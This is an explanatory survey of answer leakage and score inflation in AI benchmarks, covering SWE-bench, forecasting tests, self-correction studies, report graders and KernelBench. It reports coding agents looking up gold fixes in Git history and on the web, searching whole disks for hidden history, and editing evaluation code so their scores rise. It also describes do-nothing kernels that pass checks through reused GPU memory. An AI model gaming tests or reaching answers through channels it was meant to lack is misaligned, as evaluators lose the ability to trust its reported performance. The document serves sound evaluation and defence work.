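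The repair did not cover older copies of the images or other benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommended moving from that checked subset of SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen the older tasks in training. But the public images of SWE-bench Pro had the same history flaw.

When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, began running SWE-Bench Pro, agents found fixes both in the Git history and on the network, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In response, CAIS moved the original history to a hidden folder, gave the agent a new repository with one commit, and blocked GitHub's addresses. An agent that searches the whole disk could still find the hidden folder. This is a realistic worry because Gui saw agents search the disk even in an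 environment where the later history had been deleted. CAIS warns that stronger models may find other ways around these measures.

### Closing the history alone

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, tested leakage through code history separately from web search. They ran 17 models without internet access on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, first with the public images and then with copies that lacked the later commits. The files were identical and the agents could still read the earlier history, so removing the later commits took away very little legitimate help.

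For 11 of the 17 models, the score changed by about a point or less. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.5% to 50.6%, and the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder Next fell from 57.8% to 43.4%. Qwen3-Coder Next's developer had published a score of 44.3%, close to the result with clean history.

Gupta and colleagues also counted the tasks that a model solved after printing the exact commit with the gold fix. For Opus 4.6 this was 4.7% of the benchmark, less than the 6.9-point drop, so the count probably missed some tasks where the model used the fix. It would not include, for example, a task where the agent read the fix in a long listing of past and future changes.

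When Gupta and colleagues told the agents to read a file's history before editing it, Qwen3.6 27B's score on the public images rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. The model scored 49.7% on the clean images. The same instruction would be reasonable for a human programmer, because old commits often explain why code looks the way it does.

Access to code history does not help every model. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained its own coding agent and found that lifting a restriction on Git commands slightly lowered the agent's score. The paper attributes this to the model not being good at using the commands to find answers.

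### Cursor's rerun with history and network closed

Cursor restricted access to code history and the web at the same time. Its strict harness replaced each repository with a new one containing a single commit and blocked network access except to approved package registries, the sites from which programmers download software libraries. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score at maximum effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

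Model rankings can change when scores drop by different amounts. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages, Composer 2.5 was almost 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness and more than 4 points behind it in the strict one.

Jain also had another model audit 731 transcripts of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without showing it which attempts had passed. The auditor attributed 63% of the successful solutions to retrieving the known fix. In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it took it from the repository's history. Jain gives no error rate for the auditor.

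Cursor sells a coding agent, trains models for it and promotes its own private benchmark, so it stands to gain if people trust public benchmarks less. But its own model's score dropped the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the finding more believable.

Cursor's images also predated SWE-bench's repair, so an evaluator with current images might see a smaller drop. This probably matters little for Opus 4.8, which found far more fixes on the web than in the history. The prompt may matter more, since Jain reports that models tried to find the fix more often when told to keep working without stopping. Differences in prompts and scaffolds may also explain why Gupta and colleagues measured a 7-point drop for Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark where Cursor found almost none. Jain concludes that newer models exploit leaks far more than older ones, but the conflicting results for Opus 4.6 make that trend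 less certain.

The strict harness also blocks legitimate help, such as documentation on the web and explanations in earlier commits, and this loss may account for part of the drop. Answers may still leak, because the package registries remain open and a later release of the same software may include the fix.

### Fixes that the model could have written itself

It may seem odd that Opus 4.8 retrieved 63% of its successful solutions but lost only 14 points when Cursor closed the channels. The inflation formula shows how both can be true. The model solved about 637 of the 731 tasks, and 63% of those is about 401 tasks, or 55% of the benchmark. All 401 solutions passed, so accuracy with the leak was 100%. Inflation was 14.1 points, which means that

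0.141 = 0.55 × (1 − accuracy without the leak)

and accuracy without the leak was about 74%. In other words, the model would have solved roughly 298 of the 401 tasks unaided, and the leak gave it the other 103.

This calculation assumes that the strict harness affected only the tasks with retrieved fixes. If the agent also lost legitimate help, it could have solved more than 74% of those tasks unaided. If it still found some fixes through package registries, the true figure is lower. The 74% estimate is close to Opus 4.8's overall score of 73.0% in the strict harness, so the model does not seem to have looked up fixes mainly for tasks it couldn't solve.

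*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, shows the same pattern when only network access varies. The researchers removed later Git history from every run and tested three open-weight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times per task. A panel of three judge models read the transcripts. With network access, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solved the task in 89.6% of its runs, and in 72.1% of all runs it did so after a successful exploit. Without access, it still solved the task in 76.9% of runs.

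The panel counts writing a fix from memory of the training data as an exploit, and turning off the network cannot prevent this. With the network off, the panel still found successful recall in 34% of this model's runs. The lower score therefore excludes web lookups but may still include memorized answers. Recall is also hard to judge. Two of the researchers checked a sample of runs and agreed with the panel about success in only 70% of those with the network off, compared with 93% of those with it on.

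Ludwig and colleagues got nearly the same effect with the network on by using a prompt that told the agent to write an original solution and forbade it to look for existing ones. The share of runs in which Qwen tried to look for them fell from 90% to 14%. Qwen then scored 76.9%, the same as with the network off and the ordinary prompt.

They repeated the experiment on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks, where the models often looked for an existing solution but rarely found one. Qwen's score fell by 4.4 points without network access, although only 3.8% of its runs had succeeded with the help of a detected exploit. If the panel missed no exploits, at least part of that drop must come from chance or the loss of legitimate help, and the same may be true of small drops in other reruns.

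The table shows some of the largest changes, together with one model that hardly moved.

| Experiment | Benchmark | Channel closed | Model | Score when open | Score when closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | Later Git history | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | Later Git history | Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% |
| Gupta and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | Later Git history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% |
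| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Git history and web | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Git history and web | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | SWE-bench Multilingual | Network | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | SWE-bench Multilingual | Network | GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% |

### Forecasts with date-limited search

Forecasting tests can depend on search filters even more heavily. Waiting for events to happen takes months, so researchers often ask a model about events that have already happened. They tell it to reason as if it were an earlier date and limit its searches to pages from before then. Any later information that reaches the model is a leak under the no-time-machine requirement, even if it doesn't state the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) cites this temporal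 leakage as a reason for caution about claims that language models forecast as well as people.

Suppose a test asks, as of 1 March 2025, whether a new bridge in Port Ellery will open before 1 July, and the bridge opened in June. A February news page may keep its original date even though an editor updated it in June to report the opening. The date filter may let through a page with no date, as Perplexity warned about its own filter. An old article may appear beside a live list of today's headlines. The search engine may also rank an obscure February article about early completion first because many people linked to it after the bridge opened. In that case, the order of the results gives a hint even though every page is old.

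A hint can improve a model's forecast even if the model never sees the answer. Evaluators often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If a hint raises the model's probability from 60% to 90% for an event that happened, the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.01. If this happens on a tenth of the questions, the average for the whole test falls by 0.015, for example from 0.200 to 0.185. The transcript would contain only a more confident forecast and a list of old pages.

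To measure this inflation, an evaluator could repeat the same questions with an archive of pages saved on or before the simulated date. The archive would have to cover the same sites as the live search, because otherwise a drop in scores caused by missing pages would look like the effect of removing the leak. Evaluators can avoid the problem altogether by asking about events that have not happened yet, but then they have to wait for the answers.

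## Experiments with prompts, answer-based filters and grader feedback

Experiments on prompts, filters and graders avoid the main difficulty of blocking web search, since closing these channels rarely removes legitimate help.

### Answers in error messages and task notes

Leaks can help the control condition instead of the method under test. In the experiment behind *Self-Reflective APIs*, this almost hid the effect the researchers were looking for.

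An API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another. When an API rejects a request, it usually returns a short error message meant for human programmers. The researchers wanted to know whether AI agents recover better if the reply also lists the exact changes that would make the request succeed. They built an API for converting recipes, with a validator that enforces rules a model could not easily guess. One rule forbids coconut milk in French dishes, and another accepts only certain brands of gluten-free flour for people with coeliac disease. An agent could retry up to five times, and it received one of three kinds of reply to a bad request:

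- A generic reply reported only that validation had failed.
- A verbose reply explained each problem in plain English, for example that coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine.
- A reflective reply gave the same explanation and a structured list of fixes, such as the full name of an approved flour.

The experiment mainly compared verbose and reflective replies, which roughly tied in an early version. The researchers traced the tie to the validator's messages, which contained brand names, exact amounts and replacement ingredients. Agents in the verbose condition were therefore also getting the fixes, but written as prose.

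The researchers rewrote the messages to describe the problem without solving it, but the gap did not widen as much as expected. They then found that the test program copied two fields of the task file, the description and the success criteria, into every prompt. The researchers had written these notes for themselves, and in one they had written that the agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream.

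The notes skewed the comparison even though the agent received them in all three conditions. They contained the fix, which the reflective reply had already given, so they helped little in that condition. They helped much more in the two control conditions, where the reply was generic or verbose, and this shrank the difference in scores.

After repairing both leaks, the researchers ran ten tasks three times with each combination of model and kind of reply. The table shows, for each combination, the share of the 30 attempts that succeeded.

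| Model | Generic reply | Verbose reply | Reflective reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The advantage of reflective over verbose replies is statistically significant for the two Claude models but not for GPT-4o mini. On a task with three errors at once, agents failed all nine attempts with verbose replies and succeeded in seven of nine with reflective ones.

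The researchers conclude that structure beats verbosity, but in the repaired experiment the reflective replies differ from the verbose ones both in format and in containing the answer. The early tie suggests that the answer matters more than the format, since agents did about as well when they found the fixes in ordinary prose. The leaking task notes make that tie hard to interpret, so a better test would use clean prompts and give the same fixes once in prose and once in structured form.

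The researchers began looking for leaks because a tie surprised them. This is also a little worrying, because a leak that favoured reflective replies would have produced the result they expected, and they might never have searched for it.

### Scanning prompts for answers

The researchers wrote a script to catch such leaks before a test starts. It collects the correct fixes from the validator's code and adds a hand-made list of phrases that would give an answer away, such as the scaling ratio "1.625" or the worked example "11 eggs". The script then searches every task field the model can see and reports a failure if it finds a match.

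This kind of scan misses any hint that isn't on its list. In a task about meringue, for instance, the repaired error message contained none of the listed fixes, but it named a concept that amounted to a complete instruction. Agents in that task did as well with verbose replies as with reflective ones.

Broader search terms cause false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, scans each run's files, model calls and event logs for signs of a leak, and the scan is deliberately tuned to over-report. It produced 348 hits across seven tasks. People read them all in context and found no real leak. One phrase that triggered the scan was "ground truth", which the agents used for test cases they had made up themselves.

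### Self-correction with an oracle label

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. Two of the methods, RCI and Reflexion, used an oracle label to decide when to stop. The procedure went as follows:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The harness compares the answer with the gold answer, and stops if they match.
3. If they do not match, the harness asks the model to review its answer and describe any problems.
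4. The model answers again with its review in view, and the harness returns to the comparison.

The gold answer determines which responses the model can change, even though the model never sees it. Because the harness lets the model revise only wrong answers, the score cannot fall, and a lucky guess raises it.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure with the label and then without it, which left the models to decide for themselves whether to keep each answer. The experiments used GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions testing everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). The models could revise an answer up to twice.

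| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Revision with the label | Revision without the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Huang and colleagues found that self-correction raised every score when it had access to the label and lowered every score when it didn't, so the label inflated scores by more than the apparent gain. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 appeared to gain 14 points from self-correction with the label, but it scored 48 points lower when they removed that access.

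Much of the apparent gain could also have come from guessing. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that retried its wrong answers by picking at random among the untried options would have risen from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, compared with 89.7% for GPT-3.5.

When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA, probably because many of the wrong options look relevant and asking the model to review its answer encourages it to pick another. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, a judgement that the oracle label had previously supplied.

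Huang and colleagues found a related flaw in a test of Self-Refine in which a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly say that the model had to use all of them, but the later feedback did. In the original test, revision raised the share of concepts used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. As in the recipe experiment, the researchers had given one condition information that the other needed, though no gold answer leaked here.

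### Self-correction tests in 2026

The 2023 results come from models that are now old, and they do not show that self-correction is impossible. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found that many studies had not defined their research question in enough detail. It separates the question of what a model can correct by itself from whether outside information can improve on the model's best initial answer.

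Researchers now commonly test self-correction without giving the model an oracle label during revision. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without feedback from labels, tools or humans, and found that revision improved the combined results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that require assigning true and false values to satisfy a formula, where a proposed solution is easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on these puzzles rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, but its score on multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

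Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the extra computation. Such a comparison could matter, because Huang and colleagues had found that, with nine responses each, a majority vote over independent answers scored 88.2% on GSM8K and debate among copies of a model scored 83.0%.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) counts corrections and new mistakes separately. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of 29 open-weight models and three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B made a large net gain on GSM8K by correcting 381 wrong answers, but it also changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, almost a fifth of those it first got right.

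Zhang also trained a gate, a small classifier that uses the first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. Zhang used gold labels in training to identify which revisions helped, but the gate does not receive them when it makes a decision. On a benchmark of yes-or-no reading questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised all of them and 86.0% with the gate. Using labels this way is legitimate if the gate is trained and tested on different questions. Zhang's training script reports any overlap between the two sets but runs anyway, and the surviving records do not confirm that the sets were separate for every result. Zhang therefore treats the gate's scores as exploratory.

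Even with the label removed, a revision can raise the score without better reasoning, because it gives the model a second chance to write an answer that the scoring program can read. If a model runs out of space before it states its answer, the program marks the response wrong. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separated this effect from real changes of answer. In 12 combinations of model and task where a meaningful share of answers had been unreadable, changes in readability affected the score more than changes between two readable answers did.

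To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues took reasoning that the models had already written and forced the models to finish it with a readable answer. In the median case, this removed 71% of the difference between the apparent effect of revision and its effect on answers that were readable before and after revision. They also tested two much larger models, in five combinations of model and task. Revision appeared to raise scores by as much as 27.5 points, but none of the net gain came from cases where both answers were readable. The gold answer did not leak in this experiment, but someone looking only at the scores could have mistaken the result for successful self-correction.

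### Choosing evidence with the gold answer

A filter can use the gold answer without invalidating a study, provided that the study's claim takes the filter into account. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that store pages from earlier web tasks as memories, and how much a stored page helps a model answer a later question. Most pages are irrelevant to most questions, so the study used a filter to find page-question pairs worth testing. The filter selected a pair if the page contained the gold answer and few other pages did, much like the filter that kept only passages containing "1904".

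The model answered each question with and without the page. The page improved accuracy by 33 percentage points more on the selected pairs than on matched controls. One could object that the filter produced this result by using the answers to select the pairs.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried a filter that was given the page and the question but not the gold answer. On 32 pairs that the original filter had not selected, adding the page raised accuracy from 15.6% to 50.0%. On 42 control pairs, accuracy fell from 14.3% to 11.9%. The benefit of a relevant page does not depend on using the gold answer to find it, although the sample is small and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 to 70 points. The same model also chose the pairs and answered the questions, so the selection may be biased towards pairs that were easy for it.

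Yang and colleagues say that nobody could deploy their original filter, because it needs the answer to a question before anyone asks the question. Presenting its selections as the work of a real memory system would be a leak. Ordinary retrieval put only 40% of the answer-bearing pages in its top ten results.

### Knowing the grader's prompts and answer list

Developers can also build a system around the grader that will score it. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how far this could raise the scores of systems that retrieve documents and write reports from them. They used 19 report requests from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. For each request, human assessors working without a language model had written 10 to 20 gold nuggets, which are short facts written as a question and its accepted answers. The automatic grader AutoARGUE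 uses a language model to check which nuggets a report covers and whether its citations support its sentences.

The researchers' system, Crucible, first drafts a list of nuggets likely to belong in a good report. It then retrieves documents, extracts sentences that address those nuggets and assembles them into a report with citations. The researchers used Crucible to test whether scores rise when developers know what the grader measures, know the exact prompts it uses, or can predict the gold nuggets.

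For the first question, they compared Crucible with systems built for other purposes: GptResearcher, a simple pipeline that passes the top documents to a language model, and GINGER, which also works from nuggets but targets a different evaluation. They also compared it with BulletPoints, one of the best systems in the original TREC task. Crucible scored 16% to 100% higher than GINGER, depending on the measure. This is weak evidence about inside knowledge, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

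The other two tests are more informative because they change one part of Crucible at a time. The researchers simulated leaked prompts by running each candidate sentence through AutoARGUE's own checks and discarding those that failed. Filtering for citations raised the citation score by 18% to 20% relative to the basic system. Filtering for nuggets raised the number of nuggets per sentence but usually lowered the share of gold nuggets covered, because a filter can only remove material.

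Replacing Crucible's own list with the gold nuggets, to simulate perfect prediction, raised coverage of the gold nuggets by 44% to 59%. When Crucible used both the gold nuggets and the grader's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1 on all four measures.

Giving the system the gold nuggets is answer leakage. The grader's prompts contain no answers, so using them to select sentences the grader will accept is closer to grader gaming. Predicted nuggets are harder to classify. Crucible guessed one gold nugget by itself, a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson. Anticipating what a reader will want to know is part of writing a good report. But if a benchmark's builders draft the nuggets with a language model, a system based on a similar model may produce the same list without seeing the real one, and its high score would then partly reflect the similarity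 between the two models.

### Whether the reports improved

Dietz and colleagues do not regard the near-perfect scores as real achievements, but they found some signs of better reports. They compared two reports on lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, one from the basic system and one from the version with both the prompts and the nuggets. The team could not agree on which had more relevant facts. The basic report gave a wider range of figures, while the modified one identified the companies and people more clearly, and one member trusted its citations more. The comparison covered only one topic and was judged by the system's own developers, so it cannot establish whether the changes improved the reports.

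In one TREC 2025 task, the automatic grader AutoARGUE barely distinguished between versions of the system near the top of its scale, while human judges in another task found large differences between methods. AutoARGUE's citation score rose from 0.83 to 0.99 after filtering, and different versions of the system all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the task where people checked the citations, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Because the tasks differ, the gap between the two sets of scores doesn't measure how much the automatic scores were inflated.

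A system can improve and still receive a misleading score. Dietz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Clarke and Dietz, who used an automatic relevance judge to reorder search results. Human assessors agreed that the results had improved, but the judge's ranking of systems matched the human ranking much less closely once systems contained the judge. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, fell from 0.89 to 0.63, and was only 0.38 among the top ten systems.

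### Agents with access to test data and scoring code

Crucible could use only what its developers gave it, but an agent that builds machine-learning models may be able to open the test labels itself or rewrite the program that calculates its score. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tests restrictions meant to prevent both. The agents edit files in a workspace containing training code, evaluation code and data, and the harness then runs the edited code. The tasks are to predict credit risk, classify small images and identify the sentiment of sentences.

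Atinafu and Cohen tested two restrictions meant to stop agents from cheating. The first blocks the training code from reading test data or labels. The second calculates the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code outside the workspace, so the agent gains nothing by editing its own copy. They ran each task with neither restriction, with each one alone, and with both. They used a scripted attack that always tried to cheat in both ways, and "natural" agents that were told only to improve the score.

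| Restriction | Scripted attack changes the score | Scripted attack reads test data | Natural-agent runs with cheating | Extra running time with natural agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |
| Clean evaluation code | 0% | 100% | 0% | About 25–31% |
| Blocked test data | 100% | 0% | 50% | A few per cent |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | About 25–31% |

The scripted attack shows that each restriction stops only one kind of cheating. The perfect success rates show little else, because the script makes the same attempts every time, and the restrictions either block them or don't.

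The natural agents changed the evaluation code in half of their runs, and the logs record no case of them reading the test data. Atinafu and Cohen combine two agent designs with equal numbers of runs, and the rate was the same for both language models, so one design may have edited the evaluator every time and the other never. If so, the rate depends on the mix of designs and is weak evidence about agents in general.

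The absence of attempts to read test data is not very reassuring either. The language models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (7 billion), both very weak by current standards. Much stronger coding agents have searched whole disks for known fixes. The logging can also miss files that an agent reads through a separate process.

In control runs, where the agent made no changes to the workspace, using both restrictions lengthened the median run by only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the larger slowdown for natural agents to their more frequent evaluations, each of which triggers additional checks. The detectors reported no cheating in any control run. In 11 of the 240 control runs without restrictions, the reported score differed from the trusted one for no clear reason, and Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases inconclusive.

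### Effect size and frequency

Researchers who plant a leak also choose how many items it exposes. Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible every gold nugget, so the exposed share in the inflation formula was 100%. Such an experiment can measure how often a system uses the answer and how much its score rises, but it cannot show how much leaks inflate scores on other researchers' tests, where the exposed share is unknown.

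The leaks in the recipe experiment and the oracle labels in self-correction were mistakes, not planted deliberately. They show that careful researchers make such mistakes, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because errors that nobody notices go unreported.

Planting wrong answers makes it easier to measure how often a model uses leaked answers. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 hints about the answers to test questions, and made some of the hints deliberately incorrect. A model that gives the right answer after a correct hint may have worked it out alone, but a model that switches to the wrong answer suggested by a hint has very probably used the hint.

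Planted leaks can also test an audit. Yang and colleagues had to keep the program that wrote memories from seeing the later questions, so they deliberately introduced faults and required their checks to catch them. A tester who knows where each leak was planted can count the ones an audit misses. The resulting detection rate applies only to leaks similar to the planted ones.

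## Inspections of benchmark data and scoring code

An auditor can see which items are exposed by comparing a benchmark's task texts with its gold answers, without running the model under test. The auditor can also read the scoring code to see what a submission can access while the harness grades it. Inspection provides the exposed share in the inflation formula, but not the uptake or the accuracy the model would have had without the leak.

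### Solutions written into bug reports

SWE-bench takes its bug reports, called issues, from the code-hosting site GitHub. People who report a bug sometimes include the fix in the report. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, checked how often this happened in tasks solved by SWE-agent with GPT-4, then the top entry on the public leaderboard. The published results listed 286 of the 2,294 tasks as solved, and the test logs confirmed 251 of those. Three of the researchers independently compared the 251 patches with the gold patches and the issues, and settled disagreements by discussion.

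For 82 of the patches (32.67%), they found the solution in the issue or in the comments below it. One issue, from the mathematics library SymPy, contained the exact code of the fix. Another 78 patches were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and passed only because the tests were weak. Counting only the remaining 91 as correct lowers the score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Less than half of this drop comes from leaked solutions:

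| Group of tasks | Number | Contribution to the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Solution in the issue or comments | 82 | 3.6 points |
| Passed because of weak tests | 78 | 3.4 points |
| No log confirming that all tests passed | 35 | 1.5 points |
| Accepted as correct | 91 | 4.0 points |

Even 3.6 points is probably too high an estimate of inflation, because it is correct only if the agent would have failed all 82 tasks without the leak.

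The leak rate was almost the same in two smaller versions of the benchmark, at 18 of 54 solved tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 37 of 112 in SWE-bench Verified. Human reviewers had already screened Verified for clear issues and sound tests, but an issue can pass a check for clarity even if it includes its own solution.

These rates cover only solved tasks. The share of issues that contain a solution is probably lower across the whole benchmark, since a leaked solution makes a task easier to solve. Aleithan and colleagues also count solutions in the issue and in the comments together. An evaluator who gives the agent only the issue, without the comments, prevents part of this leakage.

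The researchers then built a new dataset from issues created between November 2023 and August 2024, leaving out any that contained a solution. SWE-agent with GPT-4 solved 0.55% of these. AutoCodeRover, another coding agent, scored 3.83% with GPT-4o, down from 18.83% on the original benchmark. The new issues also postdate the models' training data and may be harder, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the missing solutions alone. One system combining GPT-3.5 with simple retrieval improved from 0.17% to 0.55%. All these systems are far weaker than current agents.

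### Comparing benchmark issues with ordinary ones

A leak rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often ordinary bug reports contain the same information. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, therefore added a control group. For each of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, they looked for a bug fix outside SWE-bench from the same software project. The two fixes had to be less than about a year apart and similar in size, with issues of similar length. One task had no suitable match, which left 199 pairs.

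The researchers gave a model the project's name and an issue, and asked it to name up to three files that programmers had changed to fix the issue. An issue leaked the gold answer if it contained a complete file path or file name, as 63 benchmark issues (31.7%) and 57 control issues (28.6%) did.

The control figure shows that people who report bugs often name the file, whether or not their report ends up in a benchmark. The benchmark figure alone is therefore not good evidence that SWE-bench was built carelessly. The two figures differ by only six issues, which could easily be chance.

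A model that copies a file name from the issue gets credit for locating the bug in either group, so its accuracy still overstates how well it can work out where a bug is. The controls help test a different claim, that models do better on SWE-bench because they remember it. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam had reported in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* that models named files more accurately on SWE-bench Verified than on tasks from outside the benchmark. That gap could arise without memorization if benchmark issues named the file much more often than other issues did. The similar leak rates in the two groups make this explanation less likely, at least for the matched pairs.

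If the claim is about repairing bugs, a file name in the issue report may not be a leak, because a human programmer would receive the same report.

### What removing leaked pairs did to the sample

To compare the two groups without the leak, Yang and colleagues removed the 98 of 199 pairs in which at least one issue named a gold file. They also removed one pair whose issues described the same bug, leaving 100.

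The remaining pairs had shorter issues and came from a different mix of projects than the original sample. The benchmark issues that survived had 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed, presumably because a longer report is more likely to mention a file. The screen removed 26.7% of the pairs from the documentation tool Sphinx but 76.0% of those from the machine-learning library scikit-learn.

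On these 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark issues and 61% of the controls. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to +23 points, so the result is inconclusive. Screening out the leak removed one source of bias but halved the sample, which made the estimate less precise.

### Leaks that text searches miss

Yang and colleagues treat their leak rates as lower bounds because the search matched only verbatim names. It would miss an issue that described a file as "the module that reads dates from the log".

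They also searched for lines of code from the gold patch. Only 18 of the 199 pairs had an issue that contained a substantial line of its fix word for word. This is much less than the third that Aleithan and colleagues found, but the results are compatible. Human readers can recognise a solution described in ordinary language, and Aleithan and colleagues also read the comments and looked only at solved tasks.

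Exact matching performed badly in another part of the audit, where models had to reconstruct the main code change. A program checked whether each response contained a distinctive line of the gold patch. Two researchers read a sample of the responses and agreed that five reproduced details specific to the gold patch. The program had flagged only one of those five, along with two responses that did not meet the researchers' standard. Five cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but Yang and colleagues concluded that the program was not good enough to measure how often models reproduce solutions.

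### Legal cases that name the statute

Answers can also appear in the input texts of datasets unrelated to code. In statute prediction, a program reads a description of a legal case and predicts which laws apply. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) uses two public datasets. ILSI has more than 66,000 cases from Indian courts, with 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code as possible labels. ECtHR_B has 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights as possible labels.

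Pawar and colleagues read randomly chosen cases and found that some named the statutes the program was supposed to predict. One ILSI description mentions an arrest under Sections 302, 34 and 452, which are the gold labels. A program could learn to copy section numbers without learning anything about the crimes.

Pawar and colleagues argue that a real description of a case that has not reached court would contain only facts, but in another of their examples, the police had already registered the offence under several sections of the code. A tool that helps the police choose the sections would have to work without that information, although a lawyer who takes on the case later could legitimately use it.

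The researchers masked every number in the texts, which also removed dates and sums of money. They preferred this to searching for section numbers because courts write them in many ways, and a search would miss some. But a program can sometimes still identify a masked article from the words around it. For example, one European case mentions "the prohibition of discrimination pursuant to Article 14", and the title of Article 14 is "Prohibition of discrimination".

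The size of the inflation is unknown because Pawar and colleagues give no leak rate and report their own models' scores only on masked text. They also could not tell whether the developers of competing models had masked the numbers, so comparisons with those models may be unfair.

### Reference results left in memory

A grader can also leak an answer that it has just calculated. In each of KernelBench's 250 tasks, a model has to rewrite neural-network code as a faster kernel, a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The grader runs the original code and the new kernel on the same random inputs, checks that the results agree and compares their speeds. The gold answer is the original code's output, so it does not exist until the grader runs that code.

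Zhu and colleagues point out that KernelBench ran the original code before the new kernel. Suppose the task is to double each number in the list 3, 8, 5. The original code writes 6, 16, 10 into a block of GPU memory. GPU software commonly reuses memory without erasing it, because erasing takes time. If the new kernel receives the same block for its output, the correct numbers are already there. A kernel that does nothing can then pass the correctness check and appear extremely fast.

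*KernelBench v0.1*, from the benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists do-nothing kernels among the common exploits. The flaw is a form of answer leakage because the answer reaches the program whose output the harness scores, even though it never reaches the model that wrote the kernel.

An evaluator can prevent the tested kernel from reusing the reference result by running the kernel before that result exists. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a system that improves kernels automatically, checks on every call that the output comes from real computation.

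An evaluator can also catch a kernel that does no work by comparing its speed with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU can perform at most about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. If the harness reports a shorter time, something is wrong, although the evaluator can't tell what from the time alone. A kernel that cheats but takes longer than this minimum passes the check.

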